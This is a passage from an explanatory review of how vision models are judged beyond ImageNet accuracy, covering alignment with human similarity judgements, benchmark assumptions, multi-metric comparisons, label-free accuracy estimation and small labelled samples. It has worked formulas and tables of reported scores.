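If the information is in the embedding but has the wrong weight, a small correction might be enough. Muttenthaler and colleagues multiplied each embedding x by a matrix W and fitted W to people's choices. The similarity of images i and j becomes

S(i, j) = (W xᵢ) · (W xⱼ)

and the modelled probability that people pair a with b, leaving c as the odd one out, is

exp(S(a, b)) / [exp(S(a, b)) + exp(S(a, c)) + exp(S(b, c))]

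If the similarity is 2 for cat and dog and 0 for the candelabra with either animal, the probability of choosing the candelabra is 7.39 / 9.39, or 79%. Fitting W raises the probability of the choices people made.

The correction substantially improved agreement on objects left out of the fitting and on the two datasets of arranged pictures. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy stayed weak, at 0.222. The image–text models and the giant transformer all reached 60–61.5%, whether they had learned from 400 million images or 6.6 billion. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubt that more data alone will close the gap to 67%.

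The effect of such training on ImageNet accuracy depends on how one measures accuracy. If W is invertible, a new linear classifier can undo it, so the best accuracy a linear probe could reach stays the same. Methods that use distances directly, such as nearest neighbours, can still change in accuracy. The fitting also penalises large entries in W, which shrinks any direction that doesn't help predict the human choices. Those choices compare objects as different as a dog and a candelabra, rather than two breeds of terrier, so the fitting could easily shrink the differences between breeds.

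That fits the results on other tasks. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), simple transformations of this kind made models worse at later tasks, while a method called gLocal, which changes the broad arrangement of the embeddings but preserves each image's close neighbours, maintained or slightly improved performance. The paper also cites evidence that models trained on the human judgements behind DreamSim, a measure of overall similarity, improved at counting objects, finding a particular object again and segmentation. Agreement with people therefore need not reduce accuracy on other tasks, if training preserves fine distinctions.

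Gains on one kind of human judgement carry over only weakly to the other. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) presents AligNet, a method for training models towards human judgements about objects, and tests the trained models on the BAPPS patches. The changes were very small and mostly positive, though the original DINO got significantly worse on one part of the dataset and better on another.

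### Related objects that do not look alike

People know that a corkscrew and a wine bottle belong together, even though they look different. POPORO, a set of pictures psychologists published in 2012, can test whether a vision model's embeddings reflect such relations. Each of its 400 triplets has a query, a related object and an unrelated object that resembles the query in colour or shape. The model is right if the query's embedding is closer to the related object's than to the unrelated object's, so chance accuracy is 50%. PoporoIN is a newer set of 1,000 triplets built in the same way from ImageNet validation images.

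The table shows nine of the 20 models with published scores on both sets.

| Network | Training | ImageNet (%) | POPORO (%) | PoporoIN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Images only (VICReg) | 73.2 | 43.8 | 53.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Images and text (CLIP) | 73.3 | 66.3 | 68.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 80.4 | 48.3 | 55.9 |
| ResNet-101 | Labels | 81.9 | 48.0 | 47.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | Labels | 74.9 | 57.0 | 70.8 |
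| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 79.2 | 63.8 | 74.2 |
| ViT-B/14 | Images only (DINOv2) | 84.5 | 69.5 | 63.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | Images only (DINOv2) | 86.3 | 74.8 | 63.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | Images and text (CLIP) | 88.2 | 84.8 | 77.9 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because the networks have the same design and almost the same ImageNet accuracy. The one trained with text leads by 22.5 points on POPORO and 15.3 on PoporoIN. The other network scores below chance on POPORO, which means that matching colours and shapes lead it to wrong answers.

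Among models that share a design and training method, relatedness scores tend to rise with ImageNet accuracy, as they do for the two transformers trained on labels. But most such groups contain only two or three models, and there are exceptions. ResNet-101 scores 1.6 points higher than ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but its POPORO result differs by only one triplet and its PoporoIN score is 8 points lower. The relationship is weaker across training methods but does not disappear. Across all 20 models, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy is about 0.67 for POPORO and 0.47 for PoporoIN.

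Those two figures need some caution, because the ImageNet scores seem to come from different procedures. The 88.2% listed for CLIP's ViT-L/14 is probably a fine-tuned score, since it is higher than the 85.4% that CLIP's makers reported for a linear probe on their best model. The two ResNet-50s at 73% do not appear to have this problem.

The sets are also small. With 400 triplets, a score near 66% has a standard error of 2.4 points, which is far too small to explain a gap of 22.5 points but large enough to make many of the other gaps uncertain. PoporoIN may also favour models trained on text, since two language models proposed its pairs and only its makers checked them. On POPORO, CLIP's ViT-L/14 is better at objects of the same kind (90.7%) than at objects that are used together (77.8%). The order reverses on PoporoIN, as one would expect if the language models had suggested pairs that often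 occur together in writing.

No one has measured human performance on either set in this form, so a score of 85% could be close to it or well short of it.

### Whether models should agree with people

Some applications need a model only to judge similarity as people do. Photo compression should lose detail where nobody will notice, and image search should return what the user would call similar. For these uses, the evidence is against choosing a model by its ImageNet accuracy.

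For other uses, human judgement of similarity is a doubtful standard. Two mushrooms can look alike to most people even though only one is edible, and a model that sorts mushrooms should treat them as very different. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues suggest that medical imaging needs models with more human-like perception. That makes sense for judging whether a scan looks clear to a doctor, but much less sense for finding signs of disease that doctors overlook.

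Agreement with people also depends on the kind of judgement being tested. The features that best match human judgements of damaged patches come from the middle layers of small networks. For odd-one-out choices, the last layers match best, and the network's design hardly matters. Human judgements also change with the situation, and *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports better agreement with people when the similarity measure takes context into account.

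Human-like similarity might also make models easier to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed 377 people examples of what activates a particular feature inside a model, then asked them to click where it would be active in a new image or to describe it in words. On the clicking task, a transformer trained on labels scored 86, CLIP 79.7 and DINOv2 71, on a scale where chance is 50. Models that agreed more with people about broad categories had more understandable features. Neither performance on other tasks nor agreement with people about fine perceptual differences predicted how understandable a model's features were. The comparison covers only six models, so these relations are tentative.

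## Judging and choosing models with one benchmark

Suppose a team has to pick a vision model and knows only each candidate's ImageNet accuracy. What it can conclude depends on what it is willing to assume. Freiesleben and Zezulka set this out with an idea from educational testing, where an exam mark supports a claim about a student only together with further premises. For benchmarks they write

M(F) ∧ A → I

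M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models, A for the assumptions, and I for the inference that the two together support. Each of the three common claims about ImageNet scores needs its own assumptions as well as those in the rows above it.

| Claim | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| A model's score is close to its accuracy on new images of the same kind | The model is independent of the test images, which are a random sample from one source and numerous enough |
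| Methods that rank higher on ImageNet also rank higher on other datasets | The order survives a change of classes, image source and metric |
| Higher scores show a greater general ability to recognise images | Picking one of 1,000 classes captures the ability, the images represent those classes, and the metric rewards what counts as success |

ImageNet has enough images for the claim in the first row, but a smaller test can have too few. In a contest to predict how teenagers' lives turn out, resampling the test data changed the winner for predicting school grades more than half the time. ImageNet's weak point is independence, because researchers have reused the same validation images for years. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that such reuse doesn't always invalidate a score, though guaranteeing the same precision can require many more images.

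The claim about ranking holds for many collections of photographs, but much less well for camera-trap, retinal and cassava-leaf images. The claim about general ability is the hardest to defend, partly because of the metric. Under top-5 scoring, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" count as correct for a miniature schnauzer, while five sensible guesses about a dog on a street count as wrong if none is the labelled breed. Top-1 scoring avoids the first problem by counting only the top guess, but it marks even more sensible alternatives as wrong.

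For choosing a model, Freiesleben and Zezulka also require that the selection rule reflect the benefits and drawbacks, treat groups fairly and have no harmful side effects. ImageNet accuracy counts every mistake equally, which may suit a photo album but not a wildlife camera that must never miss a particular endangered species.

### For and against a single benchmark

Shared benchmarks began as a way to check researchers' promises. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked students to build much of a visual system in one summer. DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded much of this work, later struggled to tell whether the field was making progress, so in the late 1980s it adopted public training data, narrowly defined tasks and scoring on unseen examples.

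ImageNet still offers those advantages. Testing a classifier takes one pass over 50,000 labeled images, and published scores exist for a huge number of models. Its ranking of major designs is also stable. *ImageNot* reproduced it on a dataset with entirely different classes. A single standard test also limits cherry-picking, because researchers who can choose among several benchmarks may report only those where their method wins.

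When one benchmark dominates a field, it favours methods that suit its quirks. EVA-02 tends to reproduce labels that later annotators rejected, which may be an example. Models with the same score can also differ in ways the score doesn't show.

### Models with the same ImageNet accuracy

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared four models of similar size to find differences that ImageNet accuracy doesn't show. Two are supervised models, a vision transformer (ViT) and a modern convolutional network (ConvNeXt), with identical ImageNet accuracy. The other two are CLIP models with the same designs. The researchers fitted linear probes on VTAB, a collection of 19 datasets. Its "specialised" group includes medical and satellite images, and its "structured" group includes tasks such as counting objects and judging distance.

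| Model | ImageNet (%) | Natural images (%) | Specialised (%) | Structured (%) | All 19 datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, supervised | 85.5 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 45.4 | 67.8 |
| ConvNeXt, supervised | 85.5 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 50.0 | 71.0 |
| ViT, CLIP | 67.0 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 50.9 | 72.2 |
| ConvNeXt, CLIP | 66.3 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 51.2 | 72.2 |

The two supervised models tied on ImageNet but differed by 3.2 points on VTAB. ConvNeXt was also better calibrated, meaning its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. It performed better on computer-generated pictures and when scale or resolution changed. The transformer relied more on shape and less on texture. But the two designs did about equally well on average on shifted versions of ImageNet, so testing them only on those would have missed many of these differences.

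These differences may come from how the models were trained rather than from their designs. Vishniakov and colleagues used pretrained models with different training recipes, and Kornblith and colleagues had found that small training choices can noticeably change how well frozen features transfer. The cause matters less than the differences themselves to someone choosing between two finished models.

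The ImageNet scores in the CLIP rows are zero-shot, while the VTAB scores come from trained probes, so the 18-point deficit on ImageNet is partly due to the difference in evaluation procedure.

A similar problem affects the finding that CLIP models make fewer mistakes "relative to their ImageNet accuracy". The measure divides a model's error rate on, say, dark images by its error rate on all images. If the supervised and CLIP transformers both got 40% of dark images wrong, the ratio would be 40/14.5 = 2.8 for the supervised model and 40/33 = 1.2 for CLIP. CLIP would look better only because it makes more mistakes overall.

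Vishniakov and colleagues recommend the supervised ConvNeXt for images similar to ImageNet's and CLIP models for very different ones. This is a reasonable starting point, though it is based on only a few models.

### Nine measures at once

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compares many more models, 326 in all. Besides accuracy, it measures three kinds of robustness (to adversarial attacks, to corruptions such as blur, and to other styles of picture), calibration, how evenly accuracy is spread over classes, reliance on the object instead of the background, reliance on shape, and model size.

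Most of these qualities improve together, so ImageNet accuracy is a fair first guide to many of them. The paper contradicts itself on calibration. It reports in one passage that more accurate models are better calibrated, but in another it omits accuracy from the list of measures that correlate with calibration.

Groups of models with the same average ImageNet accuracy can handle distribution shifts differently. Recent convolutional networks and transformers of matching size both averaged 81% on ImageNet. On drawings, silhouettes and similar pictures, the convolutional networks kept 54% of that accuracy and the transformers kept 62%, which means they classified very roughly 44% and 50% of the pictures correctly.

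Training recipes made an even larger difference. A long modern recipe called A1 raised average accuracy only from 79% to 80%, but the share of that accuracy models kept rose from 12% to 47% under adversarial attacks and fell from 50% to 6% on corrupted images. The models therefore classified only about 5% of corrupted images correctly, which is so low for good classifiers that it is worth checking for an error in how they were run.

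To combine the measures, Hesse and colleagues express each score as a number of standard deviations from the average model and take a weighted mean:

QUBA = [sum of wᵢ × (sᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ] / (sum of wᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the model's score on measure i, μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation across models, and wᵢ is the weight. Calibration error and size have their signs flipped because lower values are better. Suppose a model is 1 standard deviation better than average in accuracy and 2 standard deviations worse in size, and only these two measures count. With equal weights, it scores −0.5. If accuracy counts double, it scores 0.

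The ranking therefore depends on what the user needs. By default, accuracy and size each get a sixth of the total weight. CLIP ViT-L/14 ranks 243rd of 326, largely because of its size and poor calibration, but it keeps its accuracy on drawings and similar pictures better than any of the top five models. Someone who wants to classify drawings should use that measure instead of the total.

### A high correlation and a close choice

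Even a strong correlation with ImageNet accuracy can be nearly useless for choosing between two good models. Suppose many models are spread evenly from 55% to 90% on ImageNet, and their ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.95 with their accuracy on some new task. Suppose also that each additional point on ImageNet corresponds, on average, to one additional point on the task.

The ImageNet scores have a standard deviation of 35/√12 = 10.1 points. Rearranging the formula for range restriction gives the scatter of models around the line:

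e = b·s·√(1/r² − 1) = 1 × 10.1 × √(1/0.9025 − 1) ≈ 3.3 points

Now compare two models at 88.0% and 88.4%. The line predicts a lead of 0.4 points for the second. But each model has its own scatter of 3.3 points, so if these are independent, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 3.3 × √2 = 4.7 points. The chance that the model with the higher ImageNet score is better on the task is

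Φ(0.4 / 4.7) ≈ 53%

This is hardly better than tossing a coin, yet the choice matters because two such models typically differ by nearly 4 points on the task, about the same gap that Vishniakov and colleagues found on VTAB. To be 90% sure of picking the better model, the team would need the two to differ by 6 points on ImageNet.

The correlation still makes ImageNet accuracy useful for ruling out weak candidates, since a model at 60% is almost certainly worse on the task than one at 88%. Choosing among the strong ones requires information about the images the model will face.

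### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Images from a new setting are often easy to collect but expensive to label. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) estimate accuracy without labels by using agreement, the share of images on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong.

They plotted each pair's agreement on familiar images against its agreement on new ones, using a probit scale. When models' accuracies on the two sets fell on a straight line, the agreements did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. The line for agreement needs no new labels, so it can stand in for the line that does:

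1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled familiar images, such as the ImageNet validation set.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of models on those images and on the unlabelled new ones.
3. Convert the agreements to probits and fit a line, which gives a slope a and an intercept b.
4. Estimate each model's new accuracy from probit(new accuracy) = a × probit(familiar accuracy) + b.

For ImageNetV2, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet has a probit of 0.842, so its estimated probit on ImageNetV2 is 0.972 × 0.842 − 0.274 = 0.544, which corresponds to 70.7% accuracy. The true accuracy line, with a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, gives 68.7%. The estimate is 2 points too high, but much closer than assuming accuracy stays at 80%.

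A refined version also uses how much each particular model agrees with the others. For models A and B, it estimates the average of their two new probit accuracies as

c(A, B) = probit(new agreement) + a × [average probit of familiar accuracy − probit(familiar agreement)]

With three models, the estimate for A is c(A, B) + c(A, C) − c(B, C). Two models give only one equation for two unknowns, so the method needs at least three. With more than three, it finds the values that best fit all the pairs.

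The refined estimates were off by an average of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2 and 1.3 on satellite images from later years. The errors were larger on the two datasets where accuracy did not follow a clear line, at 5.5 points on Camelyon17, the tumour slides, and 5.0 on photographs from new wildlife cameras. Agreement did not follow a clear line on these datasets either, so users without labels can treat widely scattered agreements as a sign that the estimate is unreliable.

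It is not obvious why this works, and Baek and colleagues do not fully explain it. If a shift pushed every model towards the same wrong answer, agreement would stay high while accuracy collapsed. The matching slopes appeared only among neural networks, and even there one rebuilt version of CIFAR-10 gave noticeably different slopes, with an error of 3.9 points.

Someone with only one model can use copies saved during its training instead of a collection of models. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNetV2, this gave an average error of 3.6 points.

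### Ten label-free methods on 29 datasets

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared agreement with nine other methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They measured the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the models' true accuracies. The table shows the four methods that did best overall:

- ATC counts how many new images the model classifies with confidence above a threshold.
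- Neighbourhood invariance checks how often the model keeps its answer when an image changes slightly.
- COTT compares the model's answers on new images with the mix of labels in the familiar data.
- Agreement is the method of Baek and colleagues.

| Test set | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
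| ImageNet-R | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.51 | 0.67 | −0.64 |
| Waterbirds (worst group) | 0.22 | −0.19 | −0.88 | 0.47 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays (worst group) | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.85 | −0.53 |

On Camelyon17, the model with the highest agreement-based estimate would tend to be one of the worst. No method in the table works on every dataset, and none of the ten reached 0.7 on either of two wildlife-camera datasets.

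Spurious correlations are especially damaging. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, blond hair is correlated with being a woman, so models confidently classify blond men as not blond. High confidence then indicates a mistake, and models that share the shortcut will agree on the wrong answer. Yu and colleagues found that the problem disappeared on another dataset, which they split by class and which had no strong spurious correlation.

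The best results, rank correlations near 1 on ImageNetV2, also add little for choosing a model, because ImageNet accuracy already puts the models in almost the correct order. Agreement does add an estimate of how far accuracy falls there, which rank correlation doesn't measure.

### Ranking models without any new images

Sometimes the new images do not exist yet. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, propose a score for this case that needs only labelled images from the original source. For ImageNet, they draw 2,000 pairs of images from the same class and 2,000 from different classes. They then compare the model's output probabilities within each pair:

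STAMP = 1 − (average squared distance for same-class pairs) / (average squared distance for different-class pairs)

If the averages are 0.3 and 1.2, the score is 0.75. A high score means the outputs depend much more on the class than on what varies within it, such as lighting or background.

Across 27 ImageNet models, the rank correlation between STAMP and accuracy was 0.98 on ObjectNet and between 0.91 and 0.94 on four other shifts, including ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. After controlling for ImageNet accuracy, the correlation was still at least 0.66 on every shift, so STAMP contains information that ImageNet accuracy does not.

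On chest X-rays, STAMP alone ranked models about as well as their ordinary score on the original hospital's images. Its rank correlation with the performance of 44 models, averaged over four outside collections, was 0.715, compared with 0.727 for the ordinary score. STAMP also added information beyond the ordinary score, since its correlation with performance on a collection from Vietnam was still 0.545 after controlling for that score. The correlation for agreement averaged only 0.320, even though agreement uses the new images.

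STAMP ranks models but doesn't estimate their accuracy, and its ranking is the same whatever the new images are. If one model is better on drawings and another on cluttered rooms, a single ranking must be wrong for one of those kinds of image. Mahbub and Biswas also report that very confident outputs can distort the score. STAMP is therefore most useful as a second check alongside ImageNet accuracy when no one can collect the target images.

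### Labelling 500 images

Where new images are available, the simplest method is to label some of them. If a model gets 400 of 500 randomly chosen images right, its estimated accuracy is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 0.80 ± 0.035

The true accuracy probably lies between 76.5% and 83.5%. The margin of error is 4.4 points for a model near 50% accuracy and 2.6 points for one near 90%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

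A small labelled sample is competitive with the label-free methods. For a model with 68% accuracy on ImageNetV2, an estimate from 500 labels would be off by an average of 1.7 points. Agreement is off by 2.1 points, about the same as an estimate from 330 labels. On Camelyon17, agreement is off by 5.5 points, which is about the error that 35 independent labels would give for a model with 80% accuracy. The labelled sample also works when the shift breaks the linear trend, which is when a user most needs a reliable estimate.

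Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than comparing separate estimates, because only the images that exactly one model gets right can separate them. Suppose model A alone is right on 40 of the 500 images and model B alone on 25. A leads by 15 images, or 3 points, with a margin of

1.96 × √(40 + 25 − 15²/500) / 500 ≈ 3.1 points

Treating the results as two separate samples would give a margin of about 5 points. Even the smaller margin leaves some doubt about which model is better. But in the hypothetical case of two models near 88%, choosing the model that scores higher on such a sample would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 53% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy.

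Like any benchmark, the sample should be a random draw from the images the model will face. 500 patches from a handful of tumour slides contain far less information than 500 patches from different patients. With 1,000 classes, 500 images also provide almost no information about any single class.

A test sample also stops being independent once a team uses it to choose a model. If a team scores 20 models that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their sampling errors are independent, the winner will look about 3.3 points better than it is. The inflation is smaller in practice because models tend to fail on the same images, but a team that wants to know the winner's accuracy should label a fresh sample after choosing it.
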